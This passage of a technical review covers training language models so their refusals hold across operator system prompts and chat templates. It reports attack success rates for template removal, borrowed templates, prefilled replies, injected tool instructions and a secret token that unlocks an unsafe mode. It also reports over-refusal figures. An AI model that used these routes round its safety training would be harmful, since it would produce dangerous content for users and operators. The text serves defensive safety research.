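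The experiments by Dong and colleagues suggested that training a model to imitate a shifted version of itself changes its refusal criterion (c) but not its discriminability (d′). These figures suggest that discriminability can improve too. If safe answers on WildJailbreak count as hits and XSTest failures as false alarms, putting the policy in the prompt raises d′ only from 1.28 to 1.48 and lowers c from 0.95 to 0.31, while PolicyAlign raises d′ to 2.37 and lowers c to 0.03. But the harmful requests in this calculation are disguised and the harmless ones are not, so a model that had merely learned to refuse anything that looked disguised would show the same improvement.

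### Putting a prompt back

Wu and colleagues define success by two conditions similar to those for configuration-invariant refusal, but they apply both to only one configuration, the model with no policy in its input. Context distillation in general trains only π(y | x), the model's behaviour without a system prompt. If it succeeds, an operator can no longer weaken refusals by leaving out the safety prompt.

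Training a safety prompt's effect into a model does not directly train how the model behaves when a prompt is present, including the original prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models in 14 combinations of model and task, then put the original prompts back. In eight of the 14, accuracy fell and many answers that had been correct without the prompt became wrong. On the harmful-content task that Ye and colleagues used, between 4.8% and 7.5% of correct answers became wrong.

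To counter this, Wang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | s, x))

Training pulls the model's behaviour with the prompt towards its behaviour without it, and β sets how strongly. The behaviour without the prompt is held fixed as the reference in each update. On the harmful-content task, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell to between 2.0% and 4.2%. The paper reports only one training run per model and no matching figures for the models before distillation, so it is unclear how many of these changes distillation caused. The task also involves labelling text, and refusals might be more or less stable than labels.

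The extra term covers only the prompt s. If an operator writes a different prompt o that tells the model to answer everything, the training does not determine how the model responds, because neither term of the loss involves π(y | o, x). The distilled safety prompt could even become a default that any explicit instruction overrides, since models learn elsewhere in training to follow their system prompts.

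Unlike o1-preview, o1 let developers attach their own message to every conversation, and OpenAI warned that these messages could get around the model's guardrails. It therefore collected examples of conflicting messages and trained o1 to follow OpenAI's system message over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

The results were uneven. In one test, the system message forbade a certain phrase and the developer's message was designed to trick the model into writing it. o1 avoided the phrase in 70% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. When the model had to protect a password instead, o1 succeeded in 96% of cases and GPT-4o in 69%. Neither test involved harmful requests, so they measure only how reliably the model follows a higher-ranking instruction when a developer's message conflicts with it.

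## Training on many operator prompts

Developers can train on a large and varied sample of system prompts, since they can't predict every one that operators will write. To do this, they must decide what the right answer is under each prompt.

### What an operator may change

OpenAI's division between hard rules and adjustable defaults comes from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. No operator can lift the hard rule against helping a user make a bomb. If a user asks for a playful roast, OpenAI wants the model to generally go along, even though a lower-ranking default in the Spec discourages abuse. An operator with a comedy app could presumably set that default aside for all its users.

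OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Operators still direct their applications only within boundaries OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

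Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. It contains some "hard constraints", which Anthropic reserves for high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in, such as giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

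Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网.

The division gives different right answers for different combinations of prompt and request:

| Operator's prompt | User's request | Right answer |
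|---|---|---|
| Stick to our phone products | A poem about the sea | Decline, and offer help with phones |
| Mock the user, who has come for comedy | A roast | A roast |
| Stick to our phone products | Help making a bomb | Refuse |
| Answer every request | Help making a bomb | Refuse, against the operator's instructions |

The poem and the roast test whether the model follows its system prompt, while the bomb request under "answer every request" tests whether it refuses despite its system prompt. A training set can have thousands of examples like the poem and none like the bomb request.

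Let o be an operator's prompt, x a request and y*(o, x) the answer that training should teach. y* is a refusal for every o if x falls under a fixed limit, but it can change with o if x falls under a default.

### What a single repeated prompt teaches

Safety training under a single system prompt may produce a model that refuses only under that prompt, like model B above. Experiments with other behaviours show that models do learn to limit a behaviour to the prompt used in training. A behaviour is conditionalised on a prompt if, after fine-tuning, the model shows it much more strongly with that prompt than with a varied set of others.

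Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a technique used when training data teaches both a good trait and a bad one. The developer gives every training example a prompt that instructs the model to show the bad trait, then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. The prompt already accounts for the bad trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. But the model may also tie the good trait to the prompt.

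To check for this, researchers re-created seven set-ups from earlier work on inoculation. In one, they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 instructions with answers in French and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the French but not the capitals, so they began every training request with the same line asking for capitals. In tests without that line, the model didn't write in capitals, but it almost never wrote in French either. When they trained with thousands of rewordings of the line instead, the model answered in French without the capitals.

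Rewording worked less well in most of the other set-ups, where it brought back some of the bad trait along with the good one.

A prompt doesn't have to mention a trait to have this effect. The researchers also trained with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, and tested without them. This suppressed some traits strongly in one of the seven set-ups and moderately in four. One set-up was inconclusive. The last set-up taught the model to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and there irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better to other conversations.

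Even replacing one generic system prompt with another affected the results. A model trained to write insecure code may start to misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 as emergent misalignment. The researchers found significantly less emergent misalignment when they trained under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under one describing a helpful assistant than when they used the same prompt for both.

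In a separate experiment, the researcher fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmful medical advice for two passes through the data, with a system prompt of two unrelated words on every example. When this prompt was present, the model was as misaligned on non-medical questions as a normally fine-tuned model, but when it was absent, the model was close to the original. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice with or without the prompt.

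If refusals behave the same way, a model given safety training under one prompt would still refuse requests much like its training examples when that prompt is absent, but would often fail to refuse unfamiliar kinds of harm. A developer who removed the prompt and tested only familiar requests would miss these failures. This is a prediction. The experiments trained models on writing styles and bad behaviour, not refusals, and used only one training run per condition.

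More data under the same prompt may not help. In the experiments with French, changing the prompt suppressed the trained behaviour more when the training set was larger. Even if the system prompts vary, a model that sees one in every example can tie its behaviour to the template tokens that mark a system prompt. The training set therefore also needs examples with no system prompt. Developers can also try to repair prompt-dependent behaviour afterwards with consistency training.

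### Ranking the operator above the user

Early work on varied system prompts mainly aimed to make models obey them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text from tools such as web search. They wanted to stop users and web pages from overriding the operator.

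They generated most of their examples with language models. To make examples with compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They put the parts at different levels, for example asking for a poem in the system prompt and for Spanish in the user message, and trained the model to produce the response to the original request.

To make training examples with conflicting instructions, the researchers had a language model write a system prompt with a rule, such as never to give legal advice, and then a user message designed to get round it. The target answer was what the model would have written without seeing the trick. Alternatively, they sampled answers until a second model confirmed that one kept to the rule. When there was no sensible way to proceed, the target was a refusal. For narrow tasks such as summarising, they used context distillation,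 with a temporary prompt to treat any instructions in the text as data.

They held back some of the generated system prompts for testing and left whole types of attack out of training, including jailbreaks, which are messages written to get round a model's safety training. Compared with a model given the same general fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples, robustness was up to 63% higher on the main tests and up to 34% higher on the types of attack left out.

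The jailbreak result is most relevant to refusals, because the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system prompt. On harmful requests, the trained model was over 30% more robust than the comparison model. The ranking can't explain this, because it puts the system prompt at the top, and a model that had learned only the ranking would follow a jailbreak placed there. More likely, the model became more resistant to any text that looked like an attack.

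The over-refusal tests fit this explanation. On most of them, the trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the comparison model, but it did worse when a harmless request came with jailbreak text and when users asked innocent questions about the system prompt. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from a lower threshold for refusing suspicious text (the criterion, c) rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability, d′).

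A hierarchy with the operator at the top also has no level for rules that limit the operator. OpenAI's training of o1 added a level for the company's own system message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and makes the loss depend on the severity of a violation, which is greatest at the top level. If platform safety rules rank above the operator's prompt, following the hierarchy includes refusing harmful requests from the operator.

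### Prompts from real applications

Prompts written by a language model may not resemble those that operators write, so Mu, Lu and colleagues collected real ones for *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025). The prompts came from two platforms where people publish custom assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. The resulting data set, RealGuardrails, has 1,850 system prompts for training and 14 for testing.

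Claude 3.5 Sonnet first listed the checkable rules in each prompt, which the researchers call guardrails. It then wrote about five user messages that fit the rules and five that conflict with them, producing 18,497 messages in total. In one prompt, for example, the model must play a duck that communicates only in quacks and actions. Asking the duck its name fits the rules, while ordering it to speak English conflicts with them. The researchers included the fitting messages to limit over-refusal.

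GPT-4o wrote the answers, with access to tools such as web search. For direct preference optimisation, the researchers kept these as the better answers y⁺. As the worse answer y⁻, they used the worst of three attempts by Mistral 7B, an older model that broke the rules more often. In its standard form, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β [log π(y⁺ | o, x)/π₀(y⁺ | o, x) − log π(y⁻ | o, x)/π₀(y⁻ | o, x)])

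where σ is the logistic function, π₀ is the model before this training and β sets how closely π stays to it. Lowering the loss makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was before.

Better data for supervised fine-tuning brought modest gains, and adding preference pairs brought large ones. After both steps, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with its hierarchy methods. An earlier workshop version, *A Closer Look at System Message Robustness* (2024), found that its data brought larger gains than other data sets of similar size, so more training alone does not explain the improvement.

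A test with tools gives some idea of the downside. Mu and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the text the tools returned, and measured how often the model followed them and how often it finished the user's task.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Malicious task carried out (%) | User's task finished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24 | 24.85 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.91 | 31.82 |
| After preference training as well | 0.00 | 28.18 |

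Preference training may have made the model somewhat less useful, but the uncertainty ranges for the last two rows overlap. The researchers wrote 239 test cases by hand. Some of these fit the operator's rules, so a model that declined everything would fail them. Unlike XSTest, these evaluations don't measure over-refusal directly.

The 14 test prompts come from the same platforms as the training prompts, so they are only a mild test. The researchers filtered out obscene prompts and any without identifiable guardrails. This filtering suits a study of rule-following, but it probably removed many of the prompts that push a model towards harmful answers.

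The full training mixture of about 151,000 examples includes 20,000 from a safety data set of harmful and harmless requests. Mu and colleagues list system prompts as a feature of several other parts of the mixture, but not of this one. The model therefore probably learned to refuse harmful requests from one set of conversations and to obey operators from another, with few examples that combined the two.

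Some of the preference data trains the model to make its answers depend on the system prompt. In 10,000 of the pairs, the worse answer is a reply to the same question written for a different system prompt. Penalising that answer is right for matters of style, which the operator should decide. But if a fixed limit forbids the request, the right answer is a refusal under both prompts, so there is no reason to train the model to prefer one refusal to the other.

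Mu and colleagues also showed why operators can't rely on system prompts alone for safety. They gave five models a game prompt with between 1 and 20 extra rules, and all five came close to failing completely as the number of rules grew. The real prompts in their experiments had 5.1 guardrails on average. A model may fail to follow a safety rule when its prompt contains many other rules.

### Prompts written to fit existing answers

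It is cheaper to generate varied system prompts for data that has none. *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes SysGen, a method from Upstage AI that starts with 806,796 question-answer pairs from five public training sets. An open model reads each pair and writes a system prompt to suit it, using up to eight kinds of content, such as a role, a style or an output format. The same model then checks each part of the prompt, removes the poor parts and answers the question again with the finished prompt in place.

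The researchers compared this with training without a system prompt and with training on a single common one. The first score below, from 1 to 5, measures how well answers suit the system prompt and request in a separate benchmark called Multifacet. The second is an average over general tests.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, Multifacet | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Phi-4, Multifacet | Phi-4, general |
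|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 3.98 | 50.85 | 4.26 | 66.33 |
| One common prompt | 3.89 | 51.23 | 4.23 | 66.52 |
| Varied prompts, original answers | 4.09 | 51.89 | 4.38 | 66.12 |
| Varied prompts, new answers | 4.21 | 54.02 | 4.54 | 68.08 |

With the original answers, replacing a common prompt with varied ones raised the Multifacet score by 0.20 for Llama and 0.15 for Phi-4. A common prompt was no better than none. This supports training on varied prompts, but each varied prompt also suited its question, so relevance may explain as much of the gain as variety does. Most of the improvement in general ability came with the new answers.

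SysGen provides little information about refusals. None of its eight kinds of content is a safety rule, and operator and user instructions rarely conflict because the model writes each system prompt to suit an existing question and answer. Llama's harmlessness rating on Multifacet rose slightly, from 4.23 for the original model to 4.29, but the rating doesn't measure whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

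### Switching safety on purpose

Training can also deliberately make a model's safety behaviour depend on the system prompt. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to switch between three modes according to a short random string in the system prompt. The positive mode gives safe, constructive answers, the rejective mode refuses, and the negative mode answers without safety limits.

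For each request, the researchers had the original model write one answer in each mode. They then fine-tuned it on all three answers, each paired with its own string. The request is the same in all three examples, so the model can only use the string to determine which answer to give. Training for configuration-invariant refusal does the reverse by pairing the same harmful request with many system prompts and the same refusal, so that the system prompt carries no information about whether to refuse.

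Si and colleagues argue that one switchable model is cheaper than several specialised ones. A company could use the positive mode for customers and the negative mode to generate harmful text for its own safety tests. If a separate filter flags a request, the server could switch the model to the rejective mode. The researchers also trained the model to recognise strings for American and Chinese safety policies, so that it could follow different local rules.

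The switches usually worked. Across five English test sets, the model gave safe, constructive answers 95.8% of the time in positive mode and refused 88.6% of the time in rejective mode. In negative mode, it gave unsafe answers 67.8% of the time overall and 87% of the time on HarmBench.

The rejective mode refused 84% of the requests in XSTest. Even if it refused all 200 harmful ones, it must also have refused at least about 70% of the 250 harmless ones. The positive mode refused about 1% of the whole set.

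The researchers also tested the version with both national policies with a random string as the system prompt, and with no system prompt. They scored an unsafe answer 0, a refusal 50 and a safe, constructive answer 100, so a model that refused everything would average 50.

| Configuration | English average | Chinese average | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 78.29 | 73.66 | 60.33 |
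| Positive string | 97.45 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| No system prompt | 93.97 | 91.51 | 89.83 |
| Random string | 90.83 | 88.27 | 84.83 |

Without a valid string, the model still scored well above its starting point. Some of the drop may come from extra refusals, which also lower the score. On HarmBench with a random string, the share of unsafe answers could be from zero to about 15%. An operator therefore gains little by deleting the string, but one who knows the negative string gets harmful answers to most requests.

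Switching between the positive and rejective modes is much like adjusting a default, but the negative mode lifts fixed limits that no operator should be able to lift. Si and colleagues reply that the server adds the string that turns the mode on where users can't see it, and that the mode is an open, auditable tool for internal testing. Hiding the string protects users only as long as it stays secret, and it does nothing against a dishonest insider.

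Removing the negative mode before release may also be hard. Si and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a hidden signal and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. A company that wants harmful text for its own tests can avoid the problem by keeping a separate model to write it, though the switchable design was meant to save that expense.

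### Following a prompt and refusing in spite of it

RealGuardrails and SysGen mostly reward answers that follow the system prompt, so a model can fit the data by always following it. This works for the request for a poem or a roast, but the model would also help with a bomb if an operator's prompt included instructions to do so.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training on ordinary chat logs also gives system-labelled text more influence, even when nobody intends it, because models in those logs almost always obey the system prompt. Such data lacks the exception in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, which says the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require refusal or a safe alternative.

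It is less clear whether training a model to obey operator prompts weakens its refusals. The jailbreak tests by Wallace and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their training also included many refusals and seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general. RealGuardrails and SysGen contain much less of that kind of material. A fair test would give a model the same harmful requests before and after training on either dataset, with no system prompt, with ordinary operator prompts, and with prompts that tell it to comply.

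The missing examples would take little effort to make. Writing five harmful requests for each of the 1,850 RealGuardrails prompts would give 9,250 examples, half as many as the data set already has. A developer could also add system prompts that demand compliance and use the same preference loss, with a refusal as y⁺ and an answer that obeys the operator as y⁻. Training would then penalize the model for following the system prompt on requests that fall under fixed limits.

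Such training could also teach the model to distrust operators, and to refuse the roast that a comedy app has legitimately asked for. The data would need matching examples in which the operator changes a default and the model should comply. The developer should hold out a whole type of hostile prompt for testing, instead of a random sample. For example, the developer could train on orders to ignore the safety rules and test on claims that the operator has special permission.

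## Adding altered chat templates to safety training

A system prompt can contain legitimate instructions, but a chat template mostly marks who is speaking, so the right answer to a request is the same in every template. A developer can teach a model this by pairing each training request with several templates and one target answer. There is little published research on this approach.

### Which template changes break refusals

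Jiang and colleagues sent their 520 harmful requests to several models in each model's own template, with no template, and in other templates. These included ChatML, an OpenAI template that marks each turn with control tokens and a role label, and the Vicuna model's plainer template, which has only role labels in capitals. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge model rated harmful.

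| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | (own) |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | (own) | 77.7 |

Llama 3 kept refusing in both borrowed templates but gave harmful answers to half the requests with no template. Mistral was even safer in the borrowed templates than in its own. But Vicuna did almost as badly in ChatML as with no template, and GPT-3.5 did as badly in Vicuna's template as with none. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that safety training transfers between templates therefore holds only for some models.

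Both borrowed templates still label the model's turn as the assistant's, which may explain Llama 3's result. Without a template, nothing in the text shows that a reply should come next.

The models' vocabularies don't explain the differences. Vicuna and Llama 2 share a vocabulary, and both split ChatML's control tokens into ordinary word pieces, yet the attack success rate in ChatML was 37.9% for Vicuna and 3.3% for Llama 2. Both started from the Llama 2 base model, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

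Changing the template doesn't always require a copy of the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues accessed GPT-3.5 through a Microsoft service that let customers write the whole input, including the template. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* named both text-completion interfaces of this kind and user-defined reply openings as safety risks.

### Refusals anchored in the template tokens

The experiments by Leong and colleagues suggest why refusals depend on the template. Besides swapping activations, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Just before the reply, harmful requests shifted attention in many parts of the network away from the request and towards the template tokens after it. In one part of Llama 3 8B, attention moved from a noun in the request to the template's label for the assistant.

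They then made a similar swap at the template positions throughout a model's reply to a harmful request, which the model could still read. This roughly matched or exceeded the attack success rates of three established jailbreak methods. The difference was especially large for the Llama 3 models, which had resisted the other methods well. Leong and colleagues suggest that safety training that looks strong may depend more heavily on this shortcut.

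Ordinary jailbreaks also seem to disrupt processing in the chat template. In Llama 3 8B, successful ones weakened the harmfulness signal at every template position. When a jailbreak failed, the signal at the last few positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers.

Leong and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no training. They monitored the harmfulness signal while the model wrote its reply and strengthened the signal whenever it passed a threshold. The repair cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request until it works, from 94.3% to 11.9% for Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% for Llama 3 8B. These figures don't show whether the models also refused more harmless requests. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave the repair out, so a lasting fix has to be in the weights.

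### Fine-tuning Vicuna on altered templates

Jiang and colleagues ran an early direct test of this fix in 2024 by training Vicuna on altered templates. They chose Vicuna because it had the highest average attack success rate of their four open models. They used 60% of the harmful requests for training and 40% for testing. In the training examples, they altered the template or wrote the start of the reply, and used a predefined refusal as the target answer. They fine-tuned Vicuna for 5 or 20 epochs (complete passes through the data).

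They compared this with two defences that don't change Vicuna's weights. Self-Reminder adds text before and after the request telling the model to answer responsibly. SafeDecoding uses a second model, fine-tuned for safety, to make unsafe tokens less likely. The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured by phrase search, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation.

| Defence | Own template | No template | ChatML | Reply begun | MT-Bench |
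|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 90.6 | 52.3 | 98.5 | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.4 | 23.3 | 3.8 | 78.8 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.2 | 75.4 | 5.0 | 96.2 | 5.93 |
| Training, 5 epochs | 1.3 | 1.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 6.15 |
| Training, 20 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.02 |

Five epochs of training nearly eliminated the problem with no template but left much of it in ChatML. The attack success rate measured by the judge model also showed this pattern, falling from 40.4% to 2.6% with no template but only from 37.9% to 33.3% in ChatML. After 20 epochs, both rates were zero.

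The other two defences handled ChatML better than five epochs of training did, but they were much weaker with no template and largely failed when the start of the reply was prefilled.

Vicuna was an easy model to improve, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would add much to a model with stronger refusals. The test also altered the template in the same broad ways as the training. Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether ChatML was among the training formats. If it was, the five-epoch result shows only that the model learned it slowly. If it wasn't, the result suggests that training without a template transfers poorly to an unfamiliar one.

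The zeros are also imprecise. The published rates for the two trained models are all multiples of 1/156, which suggests a test set of 156 requests, or 30% of the 520. With no harmful answers in 156 attempts, the true rate could still be almost 2%.

Every training example in the main experiment ended in a refusal, so the most serious gap is the lack of any over-refusal test. MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions and would probably miss much of any over-refusal.

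Using a predefined refusal may make over-refusal worse. *Refuse without Refusal* compared a fixed refusal statement with 15 varied wordings, keeping the explanation that followed the same. The varied wordings led to fewer refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful, and training on the explanation alone reduced these refusals further.

### Whether the loss of helpfulness is real

Jiang and colleagues call the drop in MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02 significant, noting that 6.28 is comparable to the score of Llama 2 70B, while 6.02 is below that of Llama 2 7B. But MT-Bench doesn't separate models very finely if 0.26 points can cover the gap between models ten times apart in size, so this comparison may make the loss sound larger than it is.

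MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn conversations, which a judge model scores from 1 to 10. If the scores for individual turns had a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over all 160 turns would have a standard error of about 0.2. Asking every model the same questions removes some of this noise from a comparison, but a difference of 0.26 could still easily be due to chance.

The same researchers did three more training runs, in which they mixed ordinary instructions into the training data to see whether that would preserve helpfulness. The results make the drop look even less certain.

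| Share given | Epochs | No template (%) | ChatML (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.6 | 89.5 | 5.37 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.6 | 33.3 | 6.36 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.6 | 28.9 | 5.26 |

The scores vary by 1.10 points, more than four times the supposed loss, and one trained model scored higher than the original. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 20% and 80% refer to the ordinary instructions or to the attack examples. Both readings give an odd result, because the run with more attack examples was less robust if they refer to ordinary instructions, and the run with more ordinary instructions was less helpful if they refer to attack examples.

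Training on altered templates may well make a model less helpful, but a fall of 0.26 in single runs doesn't establish that. Calling the fall "significant" would require repeated runs or a larger test.

### Hiding the template during training

More recently, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, trained reasoning models to refuse without relying on the template. They process each harmful training request X twice, once normally and once with the model's attention to the template tokens blocked. If X′ is the blocked version and y the target reply, supervised fine-tuning minimises

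−log π(y | X) − α log π(y | X′)

where α sets the weight of the blocked version, normally 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply with the template visible. If a judge rates the reply safe enough, training also makes it more likely with the template hidden. This resembles context distillation, with the template in place of the safety prompt.

Separately, to reduce over-refusal, they mask each token of a harmful request in turn to find the ones that most affect the model's refusal. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that uses those words, and DeepSeek-R1 answers it. For supervised fine-tuning, they use 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1 and 627 of these harmless ones.

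The table shows results for a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model. The safety scores are averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the over-refusal rate over three sets of harmless ones.

| Training | Safety score, template present (%) | Safety score, template removed (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 45.2 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 |
| with hidden templates | 91.1 | 86.2 | 48.0 |
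| with look-alikes | 85.9 | 71.5 | 28.0 |
| with both | 86.1 | 82.5 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 |
| with hidden templates | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.0 |
| with look-alikes | 98.4 | 85.5 | 28.7 |
| with both | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 |

The original model was about equally unsafe with and without the template, so the trained model's dependence on the template came almost entirely from the safety training. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the safety gap between the two conditions widened within the first 40 steps, as the reward rose quickly. The gap later narrowed, but over-refusal kept rising. Liu and colleagues infer that the model first tied refusal to the template and then to sensitive words. Once the rewards were close to their maximum, little training signal remained for the model to learn anything subtler.

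In supervised fine-tuning, hiding the template alone raised the safety score measured without the template by almost nine points and did not increase over-refusal.

The harmless look-alikes greatly reduced over-refusal but made refusals more dependent on the template. A model that sees harmless requests in the same template can't refuse whenever the template is present, but it can still end up like model B above, which refuses harmful requests only in its training configuration.

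### When a smaller gap is not safer

Liu and colleagues measure dependence on the template as the difference between a model's safety scores with and without it. Their full method reduced this gap in supervised fine-tuning by 72% for the 7B model and 47% for a 14B one. But the gap also shrinks when a model becomes less safe with its template. The 14B model's score fell from 95.4% to 88.6% with the template and from 87.8% to 84.7% without it. Like the 14B model, the 4B Qwen3 model became more consistent but less safe in both configurations in supervised fine-tuning.

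The minimum in the definition of configuration-invariant refusal avoids this problem, because lowering the score in the standard setup can't raise the minimum. By that measure, the full method clearly helped in reinforcement learning for the two models where ordinary training had left the larger gaps. The safety score without the template rose from 87.9% to 91.3% for the 14B model and from 86.1% to 92.9% for the 4B model. The 7B model's score did not change, but its over-refusal fell by more than half.

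Liu and colleagues repeated the supervised experiment three times on a 1.7B Qwen3 model. On average, the full method raised the safety score without the template from 61.5% to 73.3%, while the score with the template stayed at about 85%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run. The small model still gave unsafe answers to over a quarter of the harmful requests when the template was missing.

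It is less clear how much the full method improves the model's judgement. The researchers paired 150 harmful requests with 150 harmless ones that used the same sensitive words. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7B model gave safe answers to 98.7% of the harmful requests and refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. With the full method, the figures were 98.0% and 32.7%. If safe answers are counted as refusals, discriminability (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 2.5. But this was an easy test, because the harmless requests were produced by the same procedure as the look-alikes used in training. On the independent test sets, d′ was about 2.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.4 with the full method, though the first figure is imprecise because the model almost never gave an unsafe answer.

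Training a model to rely less on the template can also reduce its reasoning ability. Increasing the weight on hidden templates fivefold in reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's safety score without the template from 93.4% to 97.0%, but lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test from 92.4% to 88.6%.

Other safety-trained reasoning models also depend on their templates. In the same tests, removing the template lowered the safety score from 90.7% to 75.3% for a 7B model trained on STAR-1, and from 96.7% to 87.7% for RealSafe-R1.

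### Unfamiliar formats and role labels

Liu and colleagues tested refusals only with the template present or removed, not with another model's template or different role labels. They also report only one over-refusal rate for each harmless test set, so it is unclear whether removing the template makes a model refuse more harmless requests. There seems to be little published work from 2025 or 2026 on training refusals with varied role labels and formats.

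A developer could easily build such a training set from existing data by putting each request into several templates, renaming the roles in some copies and leaving out some control tokens in others. Harmless requests would need the same treatment, or the model could learn to refuse whenever the format looked unusual. That would be a problem for people who fine-tune the model, because they often change its template for legitimate reasons and need it to keep answering harmless requests. Some developers might still accept it, since operators have far less reason to damage a template than to write their own system prompt.

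Testing a model only without a template can miss failures that appear with one. Across Jiang and colleagues' five trained versions of Vicuna, the attack success rate, measured by phrase search, was never above 1.3% without a template but ranged from zero to 89.5% with the ChatML template. A developer should therefore keep some whole templates out of training and test the model on those.

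## Restoring refusals after fine-tuning under an unknown template

Companies often fine-tune a released chat model for their own tasks, such as mathematics or database queries. This can weaken its refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. How much the refusals weaken depends on the templates used for fine-tuning and for deployment. Someone repairing a model that others fine-tuned may not know which template they used.

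### Fine-tuning without a safety prompt and deploying with one

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues varied the fine-tuning and test templates separately. They fine-tuned the 7B Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under each of five templates, and tested every resulting model under all five. Three of the templates use Llama 2's control tokens. The first adds nothing else, the second adds a short generic instruction from the Alpaca data set, and the third adds Llama 2's official safety prompt.

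The researchers tested safety with DirectHarm4, a set they assembled of 400 direct harmful requests in categories where fine-tuned models often fail. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, then accuracy in mathematics, both in percent. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over three runs.

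| Fine-tuned with | Tested with plain template | Tested with Alpaca text | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 / 20.3 | 4.8 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 6.5 |
| Plain template | 11.0 / 33.4 | 20.5 / 24.7 | 1.1 / 30.0 |
| Alpaca text | 8.1 / 15.6 | 46.4 / 33.1 | 1.0 / 21.8 |
| Safety prompt | 6.8 / 31.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 33.5 |

Using the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and deployment raised the attack success rate from zero to 18.1%, which is worse than never using the prompt. Fine-tuning with the plain template and adding the safety prompt only at deployment, a strategy named "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", kept the rate at 1.1% and preserved most of the gain in mathematics.

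Using different templates for fine-tuning and deployment is not enough to restore refusals. The model fine-tuned with the plain template was less safe when deployed with the Alpaca text than with the plain template. Changing the safety prompt doesn't reliably help either, because models fine-tuned with Llama 2's prompt were still noticeably less safe when deployed with a different one. Perhaps answering mathematics problems under a safety prompt teaches a model to ignore such prompts, but Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not well understood.

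The strategy also reduced the damage in other models, though not equally. For GPT-3.5, the attack success rate was 27.0% when the safety prompt was used during both fine-tuning and deployment, and 4.5% when it was used only at deployment, with almost the same accuracy. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 48.0% and 19.0%. The 19.0% rate is still about four times the model's 4.5% rate before fine-tuning.

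### Adding safety examples to the data

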